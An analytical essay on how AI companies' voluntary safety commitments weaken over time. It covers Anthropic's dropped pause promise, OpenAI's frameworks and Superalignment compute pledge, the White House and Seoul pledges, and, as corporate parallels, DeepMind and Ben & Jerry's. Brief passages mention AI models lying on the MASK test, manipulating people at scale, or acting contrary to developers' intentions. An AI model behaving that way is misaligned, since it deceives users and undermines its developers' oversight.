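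If Anthropic reaches the threshold, it must keep and analyze records of all its critical AI development, among other measures, but it does not have to stop. The policy would require a stop only in one of the situations involving competitors. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models at the end of November.

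Investors may have made the company more open about the threshold. In its first prospectus, in October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it admitted in an amended version that this had already happened, and in the next version it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose serious risks to buyers, which may explain why the news appeared in the prospectus.

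### The people who had relied on the promise

Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, says he never expected them to cause a large voluntary pause. He lists three aims: to make companies work faster on safeguards, to test rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the dangers. None of these required ironclad commitments. In its first article on the subject, METR even suggested that a policy could let a company continue if others raced ahead, as long as it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

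One critic responded by quoting a report in which Karnofsky had described commitments to delay AI development "if needed" until safeguards were ready. Karnofsky pointed to a later passage in the same report about escape clauses for companies whose rivals had not made similar commitments.

Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been fairly consistent. But other Anthropic employees had assured him that the policy was binding, and had mentioned only that it might change as the company learned more, not that it depended on other companies adopting the same rules. He argued that if the promise was conditional, Anthropic should have written the condition into the policy.

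The early versions support each side for a different period. Until October 2024, Anthropic's exception covered only extreme emergencies, so it was correct to read the promise as close to unconditional. After that, the exception covered much the same situation that Anthropic cited when it removed the promise in 2026. Williams and Freund think that many people still believed the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

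Karnofsky granted that the claim that people had made important decisions based on the promise probably had some truth to it, but he was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom. It is hard to show that the promise influenced career decisions, because few people record why they took a job. Anthropic depends on skilled staff as much as on computing, and if some of them joined partly because of the promise, they gave the company their work in return without getting any right to enforce it.

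Williams and Freund were critical at first but later became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or removed it openly. Pausing would have meant falling behind, and using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that each model added only a little danger, even when it added a lot. They preferred open removal, but thought Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

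The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, included the rewrite in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the reply by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety in the past year, such as strict filters against biological weapons and support for a California AI law when such laws were unpopular. These real sacrifices respond to the charge that Anthropic doesn't care about safety, but critics who had relied on the promise were asking whether they could count on the next one.

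Some of them also raised a conflict of interest. One commenter noted that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his wife, stood to become extremely rich when Anthropic went public. If so, the people who decide what the policy requires would lose a lot of money in a long pause. Personal financial stakes can weaken a protective term even without an outside partner, though nobody has shown that they did so here.

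### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The April 2025 version sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing one at the Critical level.

The 2025 version added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause weakens the commitment, but these conditions make it narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which applied as soon as a rival was on track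 to pass a threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed a similar course. In the first version, from May 2024, the company wrote that it would pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that one company's security achieves much less if the rest of the field lacks it. A third version, in September 2025, strengthened the framework in other ways by covering models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending safety reviews to some models used only internally.

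All three companies gave themselves more room to respond to rivals between October 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft at the time, Anthropic had several large backers, and Google DeepMind had a rich parent company. Because their funding differed so much, it can't explain why they made such similar changes within six months. They may have faced the same competitive pressure or copied one another. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, many of them modeled on Anthropic's, and they worry that others will now copy the removal of the pause promise without also adopting the new reports.

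A company can also loosen its policy by interpreting it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, which OpenAI's framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could.

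OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met its condition, though it may well have intended this reading all along. In a contract, the other party could have disputed it before the release. Schelling's tactic of calling a commitment ambiguous normally requires another negotiator, but a company can use it on its own promises without one.

The dispute had legal stakes because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken this law, which OpenAI denied. Such laws give scaling policies something like a counterparty, but they may also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules it is certain to keep. Anthropic now has a separate document for its legal obligations. Calvin called it weaker than the company's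 main policy and said that nothing in it is binding on models used only inside the company.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated promises to pause. This confirms that commitments can weaken without an outside funder demanding it, but the changes were quite different. Anthropic replaced a general promise with long risk reports, whereas OpenAI kept its requirements and added an exception in 2025. The index can't show whether any of the four would have paused under the old wording.

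### Many small pressures in place of one partner

A company with many investors, customers and rivals may still face the same pressure as one with a single demanding partner. If every investor prefers a company that will never stop scaling, turning one down doesn't help, because the next will want the same.

Competition among investors can make a safety rule more expensive to keep. Suppose a company is worth 100 to any investor if it will never pause and 90 if it might. If there is only one possible investor and the two split the value equally, the company gets 50 without the rule and 45 with it, so the rule costs it 5. If ten investors bid against each other, the company gets the full 100 or the full 90, so the rule costs it 10. The company is much richer than before, but it now bears the whole loss instead of sharing it with the investor. Managers who valued the rule at 8 would therefore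 keep it with one investor but drop it with ten.

This depends on the investors agreeing with each other. If two of the ten think a cautious company is worth just as much, they will bid its price up to 100 and the rule will cost nothing. The same holds for customers and recruits, and there is some evidence that they don't all want the same thing from a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which he says almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media, but accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is very real. He has an interest in this account, since it is the main justification for building AI at a safety-minded company.

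The filters that Anthropic built to meet ASL-3 sometimes block harmless requests. Karnofsky describes handling complaints about this, deciding which customers to exempt, and making sure that partners who offer the models on other platforms run the same filters. Anthropic promised in the 2026 rewrite to maintain or improve the filters whatever its rivals do, although they would have been an obvious thing to give up if it had shaped its policy to please customers and cloud partners. Keeping the filters does not, however, stop Anthropic from building its next model.

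The rules Anthropic dropped could have done that, which points to rivals more than to investors or customers. Microsoft paid for what it got from OpenAI, and could have promised to ask for nothing further. But Anthropic's competitors gave it nothing for dropping its promise to pause, and it had no one to negotiate with if it wanted to keep the promise. A company can sometimes escape a demanding partner by finding another one, but to escape a race it has to get all the serious competitors to slow down together, or be far enough ahead to slow down alone.

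Karnofsky's approach to safety rules suggests that some erosion happens even without a race. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain" because he fears that rules which burden the business heavily for a small benefit will provoke a backlash and lose credibility. A rule that depends on the cooperation of many busy teams, as ASL-3 did, needs their continued support, so it can weaken even in a company with no difficult partner and a comfortable lead.

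## Do public pledges hold better?

Anthropic removed its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its own policy. A company can't revise a statement this way if its rivals also signed it and a government announced it. The best-known such statements are the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and their wording has hardly changed. But a company can fail to keep a pledge without changing its wording, so the important evidence is whether companies have done what they pledged.

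### What the companies signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which lists eight promises. They agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangers, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help users recognize AI-generated audio and images. They also agreed to report what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

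The document sets no penalty for breaking a promise. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the document did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

Where a promise mentioned particular models, the July text of the White House commitments covered only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If that frontier moves, a company that never takes the lead has little to do under those promises. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the September text instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. This was a stronger promise for companies behind the leaders.

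Sixteen companies, including Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would define the point at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below that point. "In the extreme", a company that couldn't do so would not develop or deploy the model.

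The undertaking to stop in the Seoul commitments resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic later dropped from its own policy. But each company sets its own thresholds, and it may change its approach to any of the detailed undertakings, including this one, if it publicly explains why. Anthropic published its reasons at length, so it may have complied with the Seoul commitments even though it dropped its promise. These commitments have no penalty for breach either.

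### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the official wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

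The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI had the highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple the lowest, with four (13.3%).

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The three indicators for this promise covered secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could reach the weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. They list it among the companies with no points, but credit it with all three indicators in their detailed scores. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

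Public documents are also poorer evidence about this promise than about any of the others, because a company may have good reason not to describe its defenses. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate published proof, not that they found a breach. Several signatories also did little model development, so they had few weights to protect.

Other scores were probably too generous. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to a US government consortium. Many got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images because they had no models that produced either. Without the labeling promise, the average falls to about 47%.

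The study can't show how much the pledge changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but a company that wants to sell a model will do that anyway. A single set of scores also can't show whether companies got better or worse at keeping their promises over time.

### The Seoul deadline

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers pledged to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

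The Midas Project (2025) graded the Seoul signatories just after the February 2025 deadline. It found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter safety practices, and its grades reflect its opinion of the frameworks' quality as well as whether they existed.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that ten of the original 16 companies eventually published a framework. Of the other six, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi had not published one, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Of the four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks and 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

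Many companies therefore did what they had promised, at least on paper. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers, found that the frameworks are often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company is following them. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by any of the others would have scored 54%.

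More recently, the Midas Project has examined whether companies follow the frameworks they wrote. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft that was mostly placeholders and published a fuller version six months late. That version ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI got around this clear numerical limit by releasing a programming model that had scored 71.9% and arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

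An accusation that a company broke its pledge is harder to settle when the pledge sets no deadline. TIME reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and took more than a month to publish detailed information on its safety tests. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The White House text requires a report on every significant new model, but neither it nor the Seoul text sets a deadline. Google could therefore follow the wording and still leave the public without the report when it was most useful.

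### A fifth of OpenAI's computing

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It formed a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do this.

Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors. One of the six said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

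The promise was ambiguous. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, OpenAI owed 20. If its total use was 25 units in the first year and tripled every year, it would use 1,000 units over the four years, and the 20 it owed would be 2% of the total.

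In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its promise (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to allocate 20% of its computing to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. Altman wrote on social media that the company was committed to giving at least 20% "to safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI presented this as a restatement of the original promise. It had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised the whole amount to Superalignment. But the original purpose was controlling superintelligent AI, and "safety efforts" could include filters for the products OpenAI already sells. If OpenAI counts that work, it has weakened the promise without withdrawing it. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal terms, but outsiders can't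 check its progress unless it publishes figures.

### Failing quietly or revising openly

A company that no longer wants to keep a public pledge can withdraw it openly, or leave it in place and do less.

Suppose a company would lose 5 units by keeping a pledge and 8 units, in reputation, by openly withdrawing it. If it quietly broke the pledge and was found out, it would lose 12 units because it would also look dishonest. With a 25% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 3 units, so the company quietly breaks the pledge. It would keep the pledge if the chance of exposure rose above 42%.

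Regular reporting would raise that chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done about each part. They praise Anthropic for a web page that does something similar, though they don't treat it as proof that Anthropic kept its commitments.

Without such reports, outsiders mostly learn about quiet failures from insiders, so there are probably more broken pledges than the public knows about. Anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's scaling policy, but OpenAI's shortfall became public because current and former employees talked. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and some feared losing shares they had already earned, because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back shares from former staff who criticized it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that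 the company was changing its paperwork.

A pledge that a company has failed to keep can still do some good. The British lawmakers could quote the Seoul commitments to Google because the text was still there, and xAI did eventually publish a fuller framework. Once a company has deleted a rule, critics can only ask it to make a new one. But a company that openly revises a promise warns the people relying on it, and Superalignment's researchers had no such warning when they joined the team.

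Gallagher considers Anthropic's revision more important than the apparent violations by other companies, because laws that penalize a developer for breaking its published framework don't stop it from writing a weaker one.

### Rich companies fall short too

Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies will discard scaling policies once those policies become inconvenient. They argue that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. If dependence on such backers also explains why companies break public pledges, we would expect companies that need outside money to keep fewer pledges than companies that can pay for their own research.

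The White House scores show no such difference. The averages below use the detailed scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Signatories | Average score |
|---|---|
| Six private companies that relied on investors: OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI, Stability AI | 53% |
| Ten companies listed on the stock market: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce | 53% |
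| OpenAI and Anthropic alone | 82% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone | 71% |

Sixteen companies are too few for a reliable test, and the companies within each group had very different businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic may have scored well because AI models were their main product and they published a lot about those models, which this scoring method rewards. Still, Apple needed no outside funding and got the lowest score. Google, which also pays for its own research, faced one of the most prominent accusations of breaking the Seoul commitments.

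The bargaining argument gives little reason to expect public pledges like these to weaken, because a funder gains little if a lab publishes a safety report late or offers no reward for finding flaws. Microsoft also signed both sets of commitments, so asking OpenAI to ignore them would have been awkward.

Dependence more plausibly explains the Superalignment case, because products that earned money for OpenAI and Microsoft couldn't use any processor the team was using. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and could buy more only from Microsoft. But it had promised a share of the computing power it had already secured, so it could have kept the promise without asking Microsoft for anything.

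OpenAI's own executives refused the team's requests. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Another said the team had struggled from the start. More suppliers would have eased the shortage, but the team would still have needed someone senior enough to argue for its share.

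## Mission terms under a single owner: DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's

OpenAI eventually found suppliers and investors besides Microsoft. A company that sells itself to one buyer can't do that, because only the new owner can decide whether to sell it again. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's sold itself to Unilever, a consumer-goods company, in 2000. Both negotiated protective terms while they could still refuse the sale, and neither has had an alternative since. If a lack of alternatives is enough to weaken such terms, these should have disappeared quickly.

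### What DeepMind obtained from Google

Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the sale contract, so outsiders know about its protective terms only from the press and people involved. *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, from the Center for Journalism Ethics, reported soon after the sale that DeepMind had required Google to create an ethics board to oversee the safety of its AI. Other press accounts reported a second condition, that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. These reports don't establish how long the terms would last, whether the military limit covered later inventions, or whether anyone could sue over a breach.

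DeepMind also made promises that depended on staying separate from Google. Its health unit ran Streams, an app that used patients' records in several British hospitals, and DeepMind repeatedly promised never to share such data with Google. In 2018 Google took over the unit, which MIT Technology Review described as an apparent weakening of that promise. Google said the hospitals would still control the data, but patients who had trusted the separation between the two companies could no longer rely on it.

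DeepMind's managers spent years asking for more legal independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

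Google's refusal was understandable. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and few owners would keep covering losses that large at a company they no longer controlled. Google also had no need to hurry, since it kept full ownership during the talks. DeepMind's researchers could threaten to leave, but the company had little else to bargain with.

When the talks ended, DeepMind failed to gain a new right but did not lose an existing one, so the outcome was not erosion. The make-up of the ethics board may have been erosion. If the 2014 contract promised an independent board, a board of Google executives was a weaker protection, but only the contract could confirm that promise.

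### Google drops its weapons pledge

Google weakened its AI principles on February 4, 2025, when it removed a list of four "Applications we will not pursue." The list covered weapons, certain kinds of surveillance, technology likely to cause overall harm, and uses that broke international law. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found it still online on January 30.

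This pledge had a different origin from DeepMind's sale terms. Google wrote it in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, its contract with the US Defense Department, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts. It was Google's own policy, so Google could withdraw it without asking DeepMind or anyone else. The old wording also allowed some military work. Data Center Dynamics quotes its ban on technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, which would not cover logistics software, for example.

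James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, defended the change in a blog post the same day. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. Hassabis had helped sell DeepMind to Google, reportedly with a condition about military use, and now publicly supported a policy without a ban on weapons. He may have changed his mind as the technology and the world changed. But he was also a Google employee, so his support is weak evidence that DeepMind would have chosen this policy freely.

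Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023. If the reported 2014 limit had still applied to everything DeepMind made, it would have covered most of Google's advanced AI, and dropping the 2018 pledge would have changed little. The limit had therefore probably lapsed or was always narrower than press accounts suggest.

Some of DeepMind's remaining independence may have depended on Hassabis. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the technology chief who took over day-to-day control, reports directly to Google's chief executive. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

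### The contract Ben & Jerry's signed

Much more is known for certain about Ben & Jerry's than about DeepMind, because co-founder Ben Cohen put the merger agreement on the public record. The copy attached to the *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022) shows that Unilever, through a subsidiary, paid $43.60 a share and accepted an unusual board.

The Ben & Jerry's board had 11 seats. Seven went to independent directors, two to people chosen by an outside company called Meadowbrook Lane, one to a person chosen by Unilever, and one to the chief executive. Each year the independent directors picked the candidates for their own seats, and Unilever, which owned all the shares, had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. The agreement set no end date for this arrangement.

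The Ben & Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the brand name if a majority of the board reasonably judged that doing so would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finances and operations, made the final decision on the annual business plan, and appointed the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board.

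Ben & Jerry's also had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, a minimum that would rise with producer prices and the volume of ice cream sold. If prices rose by half and sales volume doubled, the minimum would be $3.3 million. The board could direct part of the money to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. After ten years, Unilever could stop the payments if the foundation's activities were no longer "reasonably acceptable" to it.

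The agreement limited who could enforce these terms. Individual directors could go to court over the appointment and removal of directors. Two named people, Jeffrey Furman and Henry Morgan, could jointly enforce promises about jobs, operations in Vermont and a $5 million fund for socially minded suppliers, and Unilever would pay their reasonable legal costs. Anyone who could enforce a term also had to sign any change to it. The companies followed this requirement at least once, in July 2000, when they revised the terms of the fund and asked Furman and Morgan for their consent.

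No outsider had a comparable right to enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand. Those clauses were promises between Unilever's subsidiary and Ben & Jerry's, and Unilever owned both after the sale.

For about two decades, this hardly mattered. Cohen and his co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, welcomed Unilever's enthusiasm for their mission when the company was sold, and in 2016 its chief executive, Jostein Solheim, still called Unilever "very visionary", according to Corporate Board Member's *Unilever’s Ben & Jerry’s Fiasco*.

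### The West Bank and the first lawsuit

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The following year Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local licensee, which would keep selling there. Unilever argued that the sale was an operational and financial decision, which the agreement left to Unilever, while Ben & Jerry's board saw it as a decision about the mission and the brand.

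Each side could find support in the agreement. The board's power over licensing applied to actions "by the CEO", and in this case Unilever itself had acted. But a separate clause barred Unilever's subsidiary from preventing Ben & Jerry's from fulfilling its duties under the agreement. The attached list of social priorities dealt mostly with matters such as packaging, farming and suppliers, but it was only illustrative, and the mission was expected to evolve. The 2000 agreement didn't specify what would happen if the two companies disagreed about a foreign conflict.

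In its *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), Ben & Jerry's asked for an injunction to protect what it had spent decades building. A judge refused in August 2022. The two sides settled that December, and the ice cream stayed on sale in the West Bank. Unilever restated its earlier promise to respect the board's "primary responsibility over Ben & Jerry’s Social Mission and Essential Brand Integrity", as quoted in a later complaint, *Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc v Unilever PLC et al*.

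### The second lawsuit and a new owner

In November 2024, less than two years after the settlement, Ben & Jerry's sued again, alleging that Unilever had censored its calls for a ceasefire in Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had also tried to suppress criticism of President Trump and had forced out a chief executive who supported its activism. It also accused Unilever of failing to pay $4.5 million due under the settlement, including $2 million to support Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever denied any censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

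The contract was again unclear, this time about whether the board could publish a statement that the owner opposed. The board could block marketing it disliked, but no clause expressly allowed it to publish such a statement.

Greenfield resigned in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that Ben & Jerry's had spoken out freely for more than 20 years under Unilever but had lost that independence. His complaint is also good evidence that the mission terms had worked for a long time.

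Unilever spun off its ice cream brands that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owned Ben & Jerry's. Within days, Ben & Jerry's (2025) announced governance changes that it said would preserve the social mission and follow the merger agreement and standard corporate codes. One change limited directors to nine years, counting years already served, which forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

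If the term limit stands, it counts as erosion, because the independent directors lost the right to renominate colleagues of their choice. *Further Support to Join Suit* (2026), a court filing by their side, quotes a former chief counsel of Unilever who once said of the board, "It isn’t like Unilever can run out the clock." Term limits are ordinary, and Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as a reason to question a director's independence. But that rule exists to stop directors from growing too close to management, and these directors were suing the owner.

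Magnum also alleged that Mittal had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The directors had answered earlier accusations in *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), arguing that only a majority of the independent directors could have requested a removal. Mittal says both companies tried to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights and is suing them for defamation, but no court has decided who is right.

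### Who is allowed to sue

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The directors had argued in *Opposition to TMICC Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the board's duty to safeguard the brand would mean nothing if the board could not go to court. Castel held that the agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missed payments.

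This reasoning concerns who may bring a claim, so it doesn't settle whether Unilever censored anyone. It may matter more for the mission than a finding on censorship would have. The board can formally have primary responsibility for the mission, but if only Ben & Jerry's can enforce that responsibility, and the owner controls Ben & Jerry's, enforcement depends on the owner letting its own subsidiary sue it.

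Days later the company appointed three new independent directors, with experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the company had added them improperly (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement. That agreement requires the independent directors in office to choose their successors, but its rule for the permanent board doesn't specify who chooses when none are left.

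The company also plans to replace the foundation. Harvey (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* that in July the foundation said Magnum had cut its funding and put its operations at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money. The clause that let the owner judge whether the foundation was acceptable had little effect while the two were on good terms, but it now gives Magnum an argument for replacing an organization that opposes it in court.

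### Has the mission suffered?

Cohen accused Magnum in June 2026 of destroying the brand by stopping it from criticizing Trump. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice", according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026). Ben & Jerry's website gives Magnum some support, because it shows that the company did not avoid all political conflict. In September, *Act Now to Protect Students* (2026) asked customers to help keep federal immigration agents away from schools, and in November *Take Action to Support Trans Rights* (2026) called on Congress to protect transgender people.

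These campaigns show that Ben & Jerry's can still take controversial positions, but not which statements it dropped or whether an independent board could now insist on one that Magnum disliked. Losing that power matters even if Magnum agrees with most of what the brand says today.

Neerman (2026) noted in *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* that the founders of Ben & Jerry's are trying to separate the brand from Magnum. A sale to a new owner would require Magnum's agreement, and Magnum is under no obvious financial pressure to sell, with quarterly revenue up by more than 12%.

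### How the two cases compare

| | DeepMind | Ben & Jerry's |
|---|---|---|
| Protective terms | Press reports of an ethics board and a limit on military use | A public contract giving the board power over the mission, the brand and its own independent seats |
| Who can enforce them | Unknown | Directors, over some rules about their seats; the company itself, over the mission |
| How long they lasted | Unclear, though Google executives dominated the ethics review by 2021 | About 21 years before the first major dispute, and 25 before the independent directors left |
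| What the owner gave at the sale | The purchase price, then years of research funding | The purchase price, at least $5 million for the foundation, and $5 million each for staff and the supplier fund |
| What the owner gave when protection weakened | No known payment | No known payment for the new board rules, and a disputed $4.5 million under the 2022 settlement |

Both companies were fully dependent on their owners from the day of the sale, so dependence can't explain the timing of the conflicts. The conflict at Ben & Jerry's began when its board made a decision that was expensive and embarrassing for Unilever. OpenAI's profit cap and AGI clause similarly weakened once they began to matter to Microsoft. An owner can tolerate a protective term for decades if it has little effect on the business. Dependence seems to matter after a conflict begins, when the company wants to refuse its owner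 but has no other backer.

The owners also didn't need to reopen the original deal, although the bargaining argument assumes a partner must. Magnum introduced new eligibility rules, and Google ran the ethics review with its own executives. An outside partner would have needed the company's signature to make changes like these.

Ben & Jerry's probably kept its independence for so long partly because its terms were detailed and public, while outsiders couldn't check DeepMind's reported terms. But Unilever also profited from a brand whose customers liked its politics, and Google had no similar reason to keep a limit on military work. Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations, but Ben & Jerry's shows that a company with a single owner doesn't always lose its protective terms quickly.

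The DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's cases don't tell us how often such terms fail, because both are well known for public fights, and owners that keep their promises don't attract lawsuits. At the news agency Reuters, for example, the terms have lasted. Reuters adopted principles protecting its independence and freedom from bias in 1941, and they stayed in force when the Canadian company Thomson bought it in 2008. Thomson's founding family controls most of the combined company's shares, but a separate company with independent directors holds a special share with voting powers it can use to defend the principles. Ben & Jerry's had no such guardian outside the company its owner controlled.

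## Can a company with alternatives hold firm? The Pentagon dispute and the delays of 2026

Ben & Jerry's had no other owner to turn to when Unilever, and later Magnum, opposed it. Anthropic was in a much stronger position in February 2026, when the US Defense Department demanded that it drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. The department was one of its many customers, and Anthropic had just announced a $30 billion investment round. If alternatives protect a mission, Anthropic should have been able to refuse, and it did. The government then tried to cut off some of its alternatives.

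### Two limits on military use

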